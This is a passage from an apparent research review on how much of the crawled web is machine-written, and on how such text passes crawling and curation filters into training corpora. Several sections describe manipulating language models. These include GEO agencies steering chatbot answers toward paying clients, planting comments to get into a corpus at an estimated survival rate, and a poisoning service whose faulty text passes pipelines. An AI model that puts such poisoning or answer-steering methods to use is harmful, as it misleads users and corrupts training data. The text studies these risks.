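A site's age may have helped it rank. About two thirds of the mostly machine-written sites in the Bing results had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. A third of these older sites had been nearly empty or inactive before ChatGPT and later became active again. HackySackGame.com, an unused address in 2013, later offered advice on injuries. The former site of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, now carried articles on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites had stayed active but switched to model output, and these grew quickly. The archive recorded new pages on the median site of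 this kind 2.3 times as often after ChatGPT's release as before, compared with 0.7 times for other sites.

Bing weighs many signals, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the text itself. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested the text alone. They took 1,000 search questions with known answers and collected ten pages from Google's top results for each. To write more pages, they chose GPT-5-nano, a small model, because a content farm would want something cheap. It wrote 20 pages per question, each merging a random selection of the originals into one article optimised for search.

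The researchers added these pages one at a time, until two thirds of the pool was machine-written. Two programs picked the best ten pages for each question. One used BM25, a refinement of the word-based TF-IDF formula. The other was a language model that judged each page's relevance. In a second test, the researchers replaced the merged articles with deliberately misleading ones. A model had drafted these without the originals, then swapped in plausible but wrong names and figures.

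| Machine-written share of the pool | Share of BM25's top ten (merged pages) | Share of the model's top ten (merged pages) | Share of BM25's top ten (misleading pages) | Share of the model's top ten (misleading pages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | under 0.1% |

Merged pages would have made up 67% of a random selection from the final pool, and both programs chose them clearly more often than that. The originals were strong competition because Google had already ranked them highly.

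Another model then answered each question from the ten pages it received. When BM25 ranked the pages, accuracy fell slightly, from 68.2% when every page was an original to 67.7% at the end. When the language model ranked them, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.2%. Someone who checked only the answers would not have noticed that machine-written pages had displaced most of the originals.

The misleading pages ranked low, but this is weaker evidence of a defence against them than it seems. BM25, which only matches words and cannot tell a true statement from a false one, also showed far fewer of these pages than their share of the pool. They may have ranked low partly because the model had not built them from pages that already ranked well. Someone more careful could mislead readers by taking a page that ranks well and changing one fact.

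Neither program could see links, the age of a site or its reputation. That may explain why Yu and colleagues found a strong preference for machine-written text while He and Govindan found almost none on Bing. On the real web, a new site's weak reputation could offset the advantage of its well-optimised text. If so, buying an old domain would let a publisher combine well-optimised text with an established reputation.

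### Getting into a chatbot's answer

When a chatbot searches the web, it retrieves several pages and passes them to a language model, which writes one answer and cites some of them. A publisher who practises GEO wants their page to be retrieved and to account for as much of the answer as possible.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to make pages more visible in AI-generated answers. For each question, language models compared the page that contributed most to the answer with the one that contributed least, and turned the differences into general rules. A model then rewrote pages to follow those rules. This raised a page's visibility by an average of 36% without reducing the quality of the answers. Visibility was measured by how much of the answer drew on the page and how early the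 page appeared in it.

The researchers ran these tests on small search systems they had built, with five pages per question, so the gain on a commercial chatbot could be quite different. The advantage should also shrink as more publishers do the same, because one page can take up more of an answer only if the others take up less.

Agencies already sell GEO on a large scale. To investigate a network in China, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, invented a company and paid an agency for two articles promoting it. They then looked at other posts from the accounts that published the articles and searched for the brands named there to find more accounts. They counted an account as part of the network if its posts showed signs of coordination, such as several accounts promoting the same brand within a day.

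This led them to 3,755 accounts on three publishing platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these accounts and classified 466,357 of the accounts' articles as paid placements. Nearly all the promotion for lesser-known brands was for ordinary goods and services, such as dehumidifiers. Many accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but the median account on the video platform Bilibili had nine followers. The usual format became a ranked list of products with the client at the top. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, such buying recommendations grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese chatbots were adding web search.

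A campaign for one bicycle brand used 188 accounts and 1,185 articles. Many of them described a "one king and four queens" hierarchy of bicycle makers, with that brand as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's chatbot to rank road bikes, it repeated this hierarchy in two of three attempts.

To measure the network's wider reach, Tang and colleagues put buyers' questions to nine chatbots and AI search services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Of the 1,580 cited pages they could retrieve, 4.5% came from accounts in the network. Including likely copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%. Counting every page that named the client raised it to 20%, but that figure includes genuine news and reviews. They chose questions that the network was targeting, so the share across all the questions people ask is presumably much lower.

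In a second set of questions, the network's clients appeared in the answers 52% of the time, and leading brands in the same categories appeared 68% of the time. The study could not show that the articles caused the clients' rate, which looks high for mostly little-known brands, and some clients had independent coverage. Publishing more did not seem to help, since the number of articles about a client was unrelated to how often it appeared. The agencies still have a reason to publish in bulk, because clients pay them for placements whether or not the articles affect chatbots' answers.

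The researchers inferred most of the placements. Only 11% named an identified client in the title, and the rest were classified from the format, the wording or the account's history. A person checked 153 articles and agreed with the labels in 89% of cases. The study traced who was promoting whom, so it does not show how many of the articles came from a language model.

The network adapts quickly. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major chatbots to recommend a fictitious product within days. By September, ranking-style titles on the main Bilibili accounts had fallen from 50% of placements the previous December to 18%, and titles phrased as buyers' questions had become more common. The accounts still showed signs of coordination. Anyone filtering articles by style would have had to start again, as search engines did when spammers moved from repeated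 keywords to links.

### Useful text with a commercial motive

Some of this text is good. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a more capable model judged that 66.8% of the merged pages gave the correct answer, compared with 51.7% of Google's top results. A plumber's machine-written page about a leaking boiler may be sound, particularly if the plumber has read it. The chatbots in Tang and colleagues' study also did more than repeat the advertising. Of their 25 answers about one client, a stock-advice firm, 19 mentioned the regulatory penalty on its record.

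Other publishers make things up. Manach found machine-written articles in Discover claiming that France would abolish banknotes and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. A frightening headline attracts clicks, and therefore advertising money, whether or not it is true, while a plumber who gives bad advice risks losing a customer.

The merged pages probably did well because each drew on several sources, so if one original lacked the answer, another might supply it. A dehumidifier guide assembled this way could be more complete than any single review. But it would contain no new measurements of how much water a machine removes or how loud it is, and twenty such guides would only reword the same few tests. The guides also compete for visitors with the people who ran those tests, who have a much higher cost per page to recover. The experiment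 kept all ten originals in the pool, so it could not show how accurate the answers would be if the original publishers stopped publishing.

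## How much of the crawled web is machine-written

Crawls don't record how a page was written, and publishers seldom say, so researchers have to estimate the machine-written share with detectors, programs that judge whether a language model wrote a text. Detectors sometimes flag human writing and miss machine writing. Published figures range from 7% to 74%, partly because of these errors but mostly because the researchers counted different things. All are lower than a 2022 Europol estimate, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

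### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Two numbers describe how accurate a detector is. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. If p is the true share of machine-written pages in a sample, then:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

The first term covers the machine-written pages that the detector catches, and the second covers the human-written pages that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives:

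p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues found that a detector called Open Pangram catches 72.5% of machine-written English text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written English web pages. Suppose it flags 250 pages out of 1,000. Then the machine-written share is (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045) = 0.301, or about 301 pages. The detector catches about 219 of these and wrongly flags about 31 of the other 699, for a total of 250.

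With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when about 14% of pages are machine-written. Below that share the raw count is too high, and above it the count is too low. If no pages were machine-written, the detector would still flag 45 in every thousand.

The estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the sensitivity were 90%, the same 250 flags would mean only 24% of the pages were machine-written. Visokay and colleagues left out one of their test collections because it came from the same source as Open Pangram's training data. Including it would have inflated the measured sensitivity to 89.9% and lowered their estimate by about a fifth.

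### About a quarter of pages

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl crawls, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted the domains in each crawl into six tiers by PageRank so that the sample would include enough of the few very well-linked sites. They then drew about 20,000 domains, picked random pages from each, and weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which excluded 42% of the captured pages.

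The researchers measured Open Pangram's false positives on pages from the 30 crawls that date from before 2022. Language models had written very little of the web by then, so nearly every flag on those pages is a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. It often flagged many pages on the same site, which suggests that site templates were causing the flags. Some of the flagged pages could have been early machine-written text. To check, the researchers ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

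Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be machine-written. The researchers instead used test collections of essays, news, reviews and other texts. Open Pangram detected only 36.3% of the machine-written texts in languages other than English.

The corrected estimate of the machine-written share for August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. At that rate it would reach a third before the end of 2027.

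| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share that a model wrote or edited |
|---|---|
| On the least-linked tier of sites | 27.5% |
| On the most-linked tier of sites | 11.6% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
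| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

These groups overlap, so the researchers also compared pages that were alike in every other respect. The differences shrank only a little, with shares of 26.4% for .com, 7.5% for .gov and 7.0% for .edu.

The most-linked tier consists of a few hundred domains, including those of WordPress.org, Harvard and the European Union. The two least-linked tiers contain 99% of all domains and about 70% of the pages, and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. Many of the sites in these two tiers belong to ordinary local businesses and organisations. Visokay and colleagues mention a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon, a French roofing contractor, a Swedish rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant.

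Page length matters for training because models learn from tokens, and long pages supply most of them. Long pages are also about twice as likely as short ones to contain machine-written text. Some of that gap may be an artefact, since detectors tend to miss more in short texts and the researchers assumed the same sensitivity for every length. But pages with machine-written text probably make up a larger share of a crawl's tokens than of its pages.

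### Other languages

The machine-written share has risen fastest among English pages, by 10.8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.8 points for pages without English. The estimate for pages without English is the least reliable in the study. It relies on one detector, which missed nearly two thirds of the non-English machine-written texts in the tests. Those texts came from models from about 2023, and the tests left out several languages, including French, Spanish and Japanese. Under plausible changes to the statistical model, the estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, while the English estimate hardly changed.

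In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues studied sentences that appear on the web in many languages. According to He and Govindan's summary, the paper found that much of the web in low-resource languages is machine-translated.

Visokay and colleagues' method treats a machine-translated page from 2020 as human-written, and any flag on it as a false positive. The 17% for pages without English is therefore an estimate of what chatbots and similar models have added. The total share of machine-produced text in a small language could be much higher.

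### How reliable the estimate is

Most variants of the statistical model that Visokay and colleagues tried gave an overall share between 22.3% and 24.2%. All of these variants assume that the detectors' error rates changed at most once after 2021. In a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers let the false positive rate drift from crawl to crawl, and the final estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Both versions fitted the pilot data about equally well.

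The researchers observe only the flagged share. When it rises, either p has risen or the detector is wrongly flagging more human-written pages. It is hard to tell which, because there is no large set of web pages from after 2021 that are certain to be human-written. The false positive rate could well have risen if, for example, people who read a lot of chatbot prose have begun to write like it.

In practice the estimate relies mostly on Open Pangram, although the researchers also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on every page with English text. The two detectors work on different principles, so they should rarely make the same mistakes. But Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram had flagged in the latest crawls, and in the fitted model, Binoculars performs barely better than chance on pages from before 2022.

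So the interval of 22.9% to 24.4% understates the uncertainty, and a true share of 15% or 30% would not be very surprising. About a quarter is still the best available estimate, and false positives would have to rise steadily and by a large amount to account for most of the growth.

### Why other counts differ

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reached a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls, and Open Pangram flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues, for English pages only, is 32.8%.

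Pew did not correct for detector errors, but that explains little of the gap. Its set-up flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that as the false positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the formula corrects Pew's 10% to 12.6%. The sensitivity figure comes from Visokay and colleagues and may be wrong for Pew's set-up.

The choice of pages and text matters more. Pew ran the detector on the whole body text of each page, whereas Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and footers and then dropped pages with too little text left. They estimate that without these steps their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages, which would close most of the gap with Pew. Corpus builders also extract the main text and discard very short documents, so Visokay and colleagues' figure with these steps applied is the better guide to what enters curation.

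Most pages in a crawl are also old, and a page unchanged since 2015 cannot be machine-written. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share in July 2026 was 35%, compared with 10% overall. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and these may not be typical of the rest.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, by Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), also estimates that 35% of new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted, but for the first half of 2025. They took English pages newly archived by the Internet Archive in each month from August 2022 to May 2025 and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each page. They did not correct for errors.

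*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the search optimisation firm Graphite, put the AI-generated share of new English-language articles at 50%. It used three detectors, while Graphite's first study, which covered 65,000 web addresses, used one. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), an article counts as AI-generated if detectors attribute most of its text to AI writing or AI assistance. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

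A flat share of new articles can partly be reconciled with the growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because the machine-written share of the whole web can rise while the share of new pages stays the same. For example, a web might start with 100 human-written pages. Each year, 20 pages picked at random disappear and 20 new ones replace them, half of them machine-written. This web would have 10 machine-written pages after one year, 18 after two and about 24 after three.

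However, it rises more slowly each year in this example, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up, so something else must explain the acceleration. Site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI, or the growth may come from pages that Graphite does not count as articles, such as a plumber's list of services. Rising false positives could also produce this pattern.

The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search optimisation tools. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports that 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 contained some AI-generated text, according to a detector that Ahrefs had built and was about to release to its customers. A page with only one machine-written paragraph could count. In another Ahrefs study, summarised by eMarketer, 86.5% of the pages that ranked highest in Google contained some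 AI-generated text, but only 4.6% were entirely AI-generated.

### Counting sites instead of pages

The strictest definition comes from He and Govindan, who count only sites whose informational prose is nearly all model output. They had good reason to avoid false positives. If 5% of sites were mostly machine-written, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the rest would be wrong about one in six of the sites it flagged.

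He and Govindan's method fetches 15 pages from a site, each with at least 200 tokens of prose, most of it not repeated elsewhere on the site. Binoculars scores each page, and a simple classifier then judges the site from the spread of the scores. To train the classifier, they treated sites crawled in 2014 as human-written and used language models to replace the main text on copies of 1,172 of them. The finished method wrongly flags few human-written sites. One of these hosts the Bible, which is so common in training data that it is as predictable to Binoculars as model output.

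He and Govindan's method classified 7.3% of 117,069 sites in crawls since 2020 as mostly machine-written. The share rose from 2.0% among sites first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% among those first archived in the first half of 2025. It then fell to 20.9% among those first archived from January to July 2026, probably because the method no longer detects text from the newest models. It detected nearly all of the 45 sites that He and Govindan generated with the commercial site builder Wix in April 2025, but none of the 67 new Wix sites they used to repeat the test in September 2026. They therefore treat their figures as minimums.

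Small sites are also missing from He and Govindan's results. Of the 1.3 million sites they began with, more than nine in ten had fewer than the 15 suitable pages required. A hair salon with only a home page and a price list could not be included, but its pages could appear in Visokay and colleagues' sample.

Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had clearly more machine-like text afterwards. When He and Govindan shuffled the page dates at random, only about 1% did. This supports the idea that part of the growth comes from rewriting or extending existing sites.

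| Study | Pages or sites counted | What counts as machine-written | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text | Written or edited by a model | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Clear signs of AI writing or editing | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Clear signs of AI writing or editing | July 2026 | 35% |
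| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Generated or assisted by AI | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Most of the text generated or assisted by AI | Since early 2025 | 50% |
| Law | New pages | Any AI-generated text | April 2025 | 74.2% |
| He and Govindan | All sites with 15 suitable pages | Nearly all prose from a model | 2020 to July 2026 | 7.3% |
| He and Govindan | Those first archived in 2026 | Nearly all prose from a model | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

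The four studies are not fully independent, because they all used detectors from one company, Pangram. Visokay's, Bestvater's and Dolezal's teams relied mainly on Pangram, and Graphite used it as one of three detectors. A blind spot in Pangram's detectors would distort all four results in the same direction. Pangram also gave Visokay's and Dolezal's teams free or subsidised use of its commercial detector, though both teams state that the company had no influence on their work.

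Bestvater and colleagues offer some evidence that does not depend on any detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes are about twice as frequent as in early 2023, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" are nearly three times as frequent. People may have picked up some of these habits themselves, and word counts alone cannot show what share of the web is machine-written, but the increases suggest that the rise in machine-written text is real.

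### Tone, variety and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the spread of AI text had changed the web. They measured several properties of the pages in each of the 33 months in their sample, then checked whether each property rose or fell along with the AI share.

AI-generated or AI-assisted pages were more alike in meaning than other pages. The researchers represented each text's meaning as a list of numbers and calculated how closely pairs of pages matched, on a scale where unrelated texts score near zero. AI pages averaged 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages, but both figures are low, so two random machine-written pages still have little in common. The two groups differed more in tone, with an average positive sentiment score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest.

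Some of this may reflect who uses AI rather than how it writes. Advertising copy is cheerful whoever writes it, and sites that are mostly machine-written are more often commercial than other sites. The researchers did not compare AI pages with human-written pages of the same kind, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

They found no significant change in writing style, repetitiveness, the number of outgoing links or factual accuracy, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed that errors had become more common. To measure accuracy, they used a language model to extract up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid fact-checkers looked for evidence. The share of claims that the fact-checkers refuted did not rise with the AI share, and if anything fell slightly.

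This is reassuring about the web as a whole, but it's weak evidence about machine-written pages. The test compared months rather than comparing AI pages with human-written ones, and with 33 monthly figures it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also counted a claim as an error only if a checker could refute it. If a machine-written guide invents a noise measurement for a dehumidifier, a checker who searches the web will probably find nothing that confirms or refutes it, so the claim won't count as an error.

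### What nobody has measured

None of these studies estimates how much of a crawl is machine-written, commercial and low in quality. The nearest figure comes from two of He and Govindan's results. They classified 7.3% of sites as mostly machine-written, and about 80% of those had a clear financial incentive, so roughly 6% of the sites they classified were both. If the same proportion holds for sites first archived in 2026, the figure for those sites would be about 17%. Both figures are shares of sites, not of pages or tokens, and both are probably too low.

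Neither figure measures quality. The 6% includes pages from plumbers and clinics as well as from link sellers and content farms. The quarter of pages that Visokay and colleagues found is a broader group, since it includes pages that a model only edited. Such a page from the French roofer may be the only place on the web that lists the towns the firm serves and the work it does.

To fill the gap, researchers would have to judge the same random sample of pages for authorship, motive and quality. Programs can already make a reasonable attempt at the first two. Quality is much more expensive to assess, because checking the important claims on many commercial pages would require trying out the products and services.

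## Which pages survive crawling and filtering

Most web pages never enter a training corpus, so the share of machine-written text in a corpus can be much larger or smaller than the share on the web. No crawler fetches everything, so much of the web is excluded before filtering begins. Filtering then removes most of what was crawled. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 pages taken directly from Common Crawl through copies of three public curation pipelines. The most lenient pipeline kept 15.3% of the pages and the strictest kept 0.2%.

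### What the crawler fetches

Common Crawl keeps a long list of page addresses and samples each crawl from it. Nagel (2022) explained on the project's mailing list, in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, that new addresses come from the previous crawl, a small side crawl just before the main one, and sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers. Common Crawl drops an address it hasn't seen for 13 months and limits the number of addresses per site.

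That limit depends on the site's harmonic centrality, and so does the number of pages in the sample. Replying to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel described a stratified sample in which every registered domain is a separate group and its centrality rank sets the sample size. To calculate the centrality of site x, take every other site y, count the links on the shortest path from y to x, and add up one divided by each count:

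H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

If 1,000 obscure sites link to a shop and nobody links to them, the shop scores 1,000. If its only link comes from a directory that a million sites link to, it scores 1 + 1,000,000/2, or 500,001. A link farm of obscure sites therefore gains little, which fits Common Crawl's (2017) description of a ranking "with less influence from spam". An expired domain that still has links from well-connected sites presumably keeps its rank when a content farm buys it. A Common Crawl blog post describes search optimisers connecting the ranking to their chances of getting into training data.

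On balance, this priority should lower the machine-written share, because the best-linked 1% of domains have the least machine-written text. Those domains supply 29% of the pages in the count by Visokay and colleagues, but the priority explains only part of that figure, since big sites also have more pages. Common Crawl also warns on its statistics page that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler avoids overloading servers and obeys site owners who restrict it.

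Changing crawl priorities could only move the machine-written share between about 12%, if every page came from the best-linked tier, and about 28%, if every page came from the least-linked tier.

### Who turns the crawler away

Site owners restrict crawlers mainly with robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file.

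*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within a single year, crawling restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4 and more than a quarter of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

Blocking varies widely across websites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in 2025, along with 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy.

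| Sites | Share that block OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| Thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| Million most visited | 10.6% |
| Shopping sites among the million | 4.0% |
| News outlets rated high for accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated mixed | 8.4% |
| News outlets rated low | 3.7% |

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Some sites also refuse a crawler's requests outright, regardless of their robots.txt file. This gap was narrower, with 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refusing two of Anthropic's crawlers.

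Both studies rely on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so they are not independent. Reputable outlets tend to be more popular, and popular sites of all kinds block crawlers more, so part of the gap may reflect money and technical staff rather than care with facts.

*Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. According to Search Engine Journal, 75% of the sites in the same data blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than any other, while 62% blocked OpenAI's. Common Crawl's is also the most blocked crawler in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the news industry standards body IPTC, at 41.3% of the sites checked. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) describes a letter urging Common Crawl to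 honour publishers' requests to remove their old pages, and counts CNN, NBC and USA Today among 20 publishers that have opted out.

When publishers block crawlers, open projects probably lose more than the leading companies do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but block others. A university team that depends on Common Crawl has no such agreement.

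The loss already shows in public corpora, though it is small in absolute terms. Between the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. More than 20% of the earlier text in FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. Yet Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in FineWeb's educational quality. The share of its text that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A quality classifier assigns that score, so the increase doesn't show whether the text became more reliable.

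Nobody has compared how often machine-written and human-written sites block crawlers, but a rough calculation suggests that blocking changes their proportions only slightly. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 pages are machine-written, and that site owners block the crawler from 4% of these, the rate for shopping sites, and from 10% of the human-written pages. The crawler can then reach 192 machine-written and 720 human-written pages, so the machine-written share rises from 20% to 21%. Blocking does, however, remove careful reporting that other pages may not replace.

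### From a comment box to the corpus

Graf and colleagues followed text all the way from a web page into a corpus. They studied comments that an outsider posts under other people's articles, and split the chance that such a comment ends up in the corpus into three parts:

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured) × P(kept)

P(placed) is the chance that a page accepts comments. P(captured) is the chance that a posted comment appears in the text extracted from the page. P(kept) is the chance that the page then passes curation.

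The researchers worked on stored copies to avoid disturbing real sites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, replaced existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the edited pages through the filters used to build the Allen Institute's Dolma 3 dataset.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
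| The page passes the hand-written rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All five | 0.13% |

The last three steps make up P(kept), which is 5.5%. The overall chance is only 0.13%, but Wikipedia supplies an even smaller share of the documents in Dolma 3, 0.067%. Someone who wanted 250 altered pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000.

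The estimate includes all pages with comments, but fewer than a quarter of them accepted comments without an account. Counting only those would lower the estimate to roughly 0.03%. The estimate also applies to only one pipeline.

Most of the losses had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed curation at 7.2%, not much more often than the altered ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters apply to whole documents, so whether a short comment survives depends mainly on the article above it.

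A commercial publisher doesn't need anyone to accept the text, so P(placed) is 1 for the dehumidifier guide. If the guide passes the language filter because it is in English, and is as likely to pass the rules and the quality classifier as the pages in this experiment, its chance of staying in the corpus after extraction is 0.288 × 0.471, or about one in seven. The true figure for such guides could be well above or below that.

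Automatically placed advertisements fail at the middle step. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 stored pages. They found no text ads, and 92.9% of the slots held only an empty container that a script fills when a visitor opens the page. When they opened 10,000 pages in a real browser, most ads loaded, but in separate frames whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Advertisers had written none of the words that did appear in the page. Most were topic links that Google generates for unsold space, and the rest was stray code.

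With P(captured) at zero, the other two factors make no difference. But this result covers only ads that an outside network chooses, because Graf and colleagues left out affiliate links, sponsored articles and other promotion that the publisher controls. A ranking that puts a paying client's dehumidifier first is part of the article text, which extraction programs are designed to keep.

### Fluent text with planted errors

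None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens to well-formed but deliberately wrong text, using the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI built to feed faulty material to crawlers. Much of that output reads like technical documentation, and nobody wrote it to sell anything.

The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026. Three people checked a sample and found at least one defect in 69.6% of the text documents, such as an invented fact or broken reasoning. One sports report mentioned a baseball team that does not exist. The researchers then ran 968 text documents through their copies of the pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline, a research corpus with particularly strict filters.

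| Text | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Raw pages, if all survivors are English | 0.7% | 31% | 54% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

The first two rows make it look as if FineWeb and C4 prefer faulty text to ordinary pages. They don't, because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English and these pipelines keep only English. Dividing by that share gives the third row, in which ordinary English pages do better than the planted text in every pipeline. (The DCLM-Baseline figures represent one planted document and about four raw pages, so they say little beyond "almost nothing gets through".)

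Zhang and colleagues found that the pipelines removed the planted text because of its documentation format, never because of its errors. The rule that caused most of the removals filtered out an even larger share of real documentation. A standard code pipeline kept 93.6% of the faulty code from the same service, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

One result suggests that the copied pipelines behave much like the originals, though they may differ. The researchers also studied a trap that sends crawlers through an endless maze of generated nonsense. Their copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the maze pages stored in Common Crawl. Two of the crawls behind the real FineWeb contained 36 maze pages, so about one should have survived at that rate. The researchers found exactly one in the released corpus.

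### How developers train quality classifiers

The common kind of quality classifier, built with a program called fastText, learns numerical weights for words and short word sequences from its good and bad examples. It then combines the weights for the words and sequences on a page into a score between 0 and 1. It is fast enough to score billions of pages, but it cannot look anything up. Developers discard the pages that score below a cut-off they choose. According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, the developers of some corpora discard around 90% of the text this way.

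The good examples increasingly come from language models, or from web pages that a language model picked:

- For DCLM-Baseline, they were popular answers from a Reddit forum that explains things simply, and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that GPT-4 mostly wrote.
- For FineWeb-Edu, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded about half a million web texts from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to imitate the grades. Pages need at least a 3.
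- For Gaperon, a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, had another Llama model grade 500,000 web pages as low, medium or high.
- For GneissWeb, a Mixtral model wrote the 190,000 machine-written examples. A larger Mixtral model picked the other 10,000 good ones from the web, along with 200,000 web pages with low grades to serve as bad examples.

Godey and colleagues included factual reliability among their six grading criteria, but the grader saw only the page itself, so it could not check claims against other sources. The small classifier that imitated the grader read at most the first 512 tokens, or roughly a page of print. An invented noise measurement for a dehumidifier, stated confidently, looks the same as a real one at both stages.

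They also noticed that such classifiers give very high scores to leaked test questions. By their rough count, 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, appear word for word in the training text of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, compared with 1% for its predecessor. Developers judge classifiers by these exam results, so a classifier that lets the questions through can look better than it is.

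### Do classifiers favour machine-written prose?

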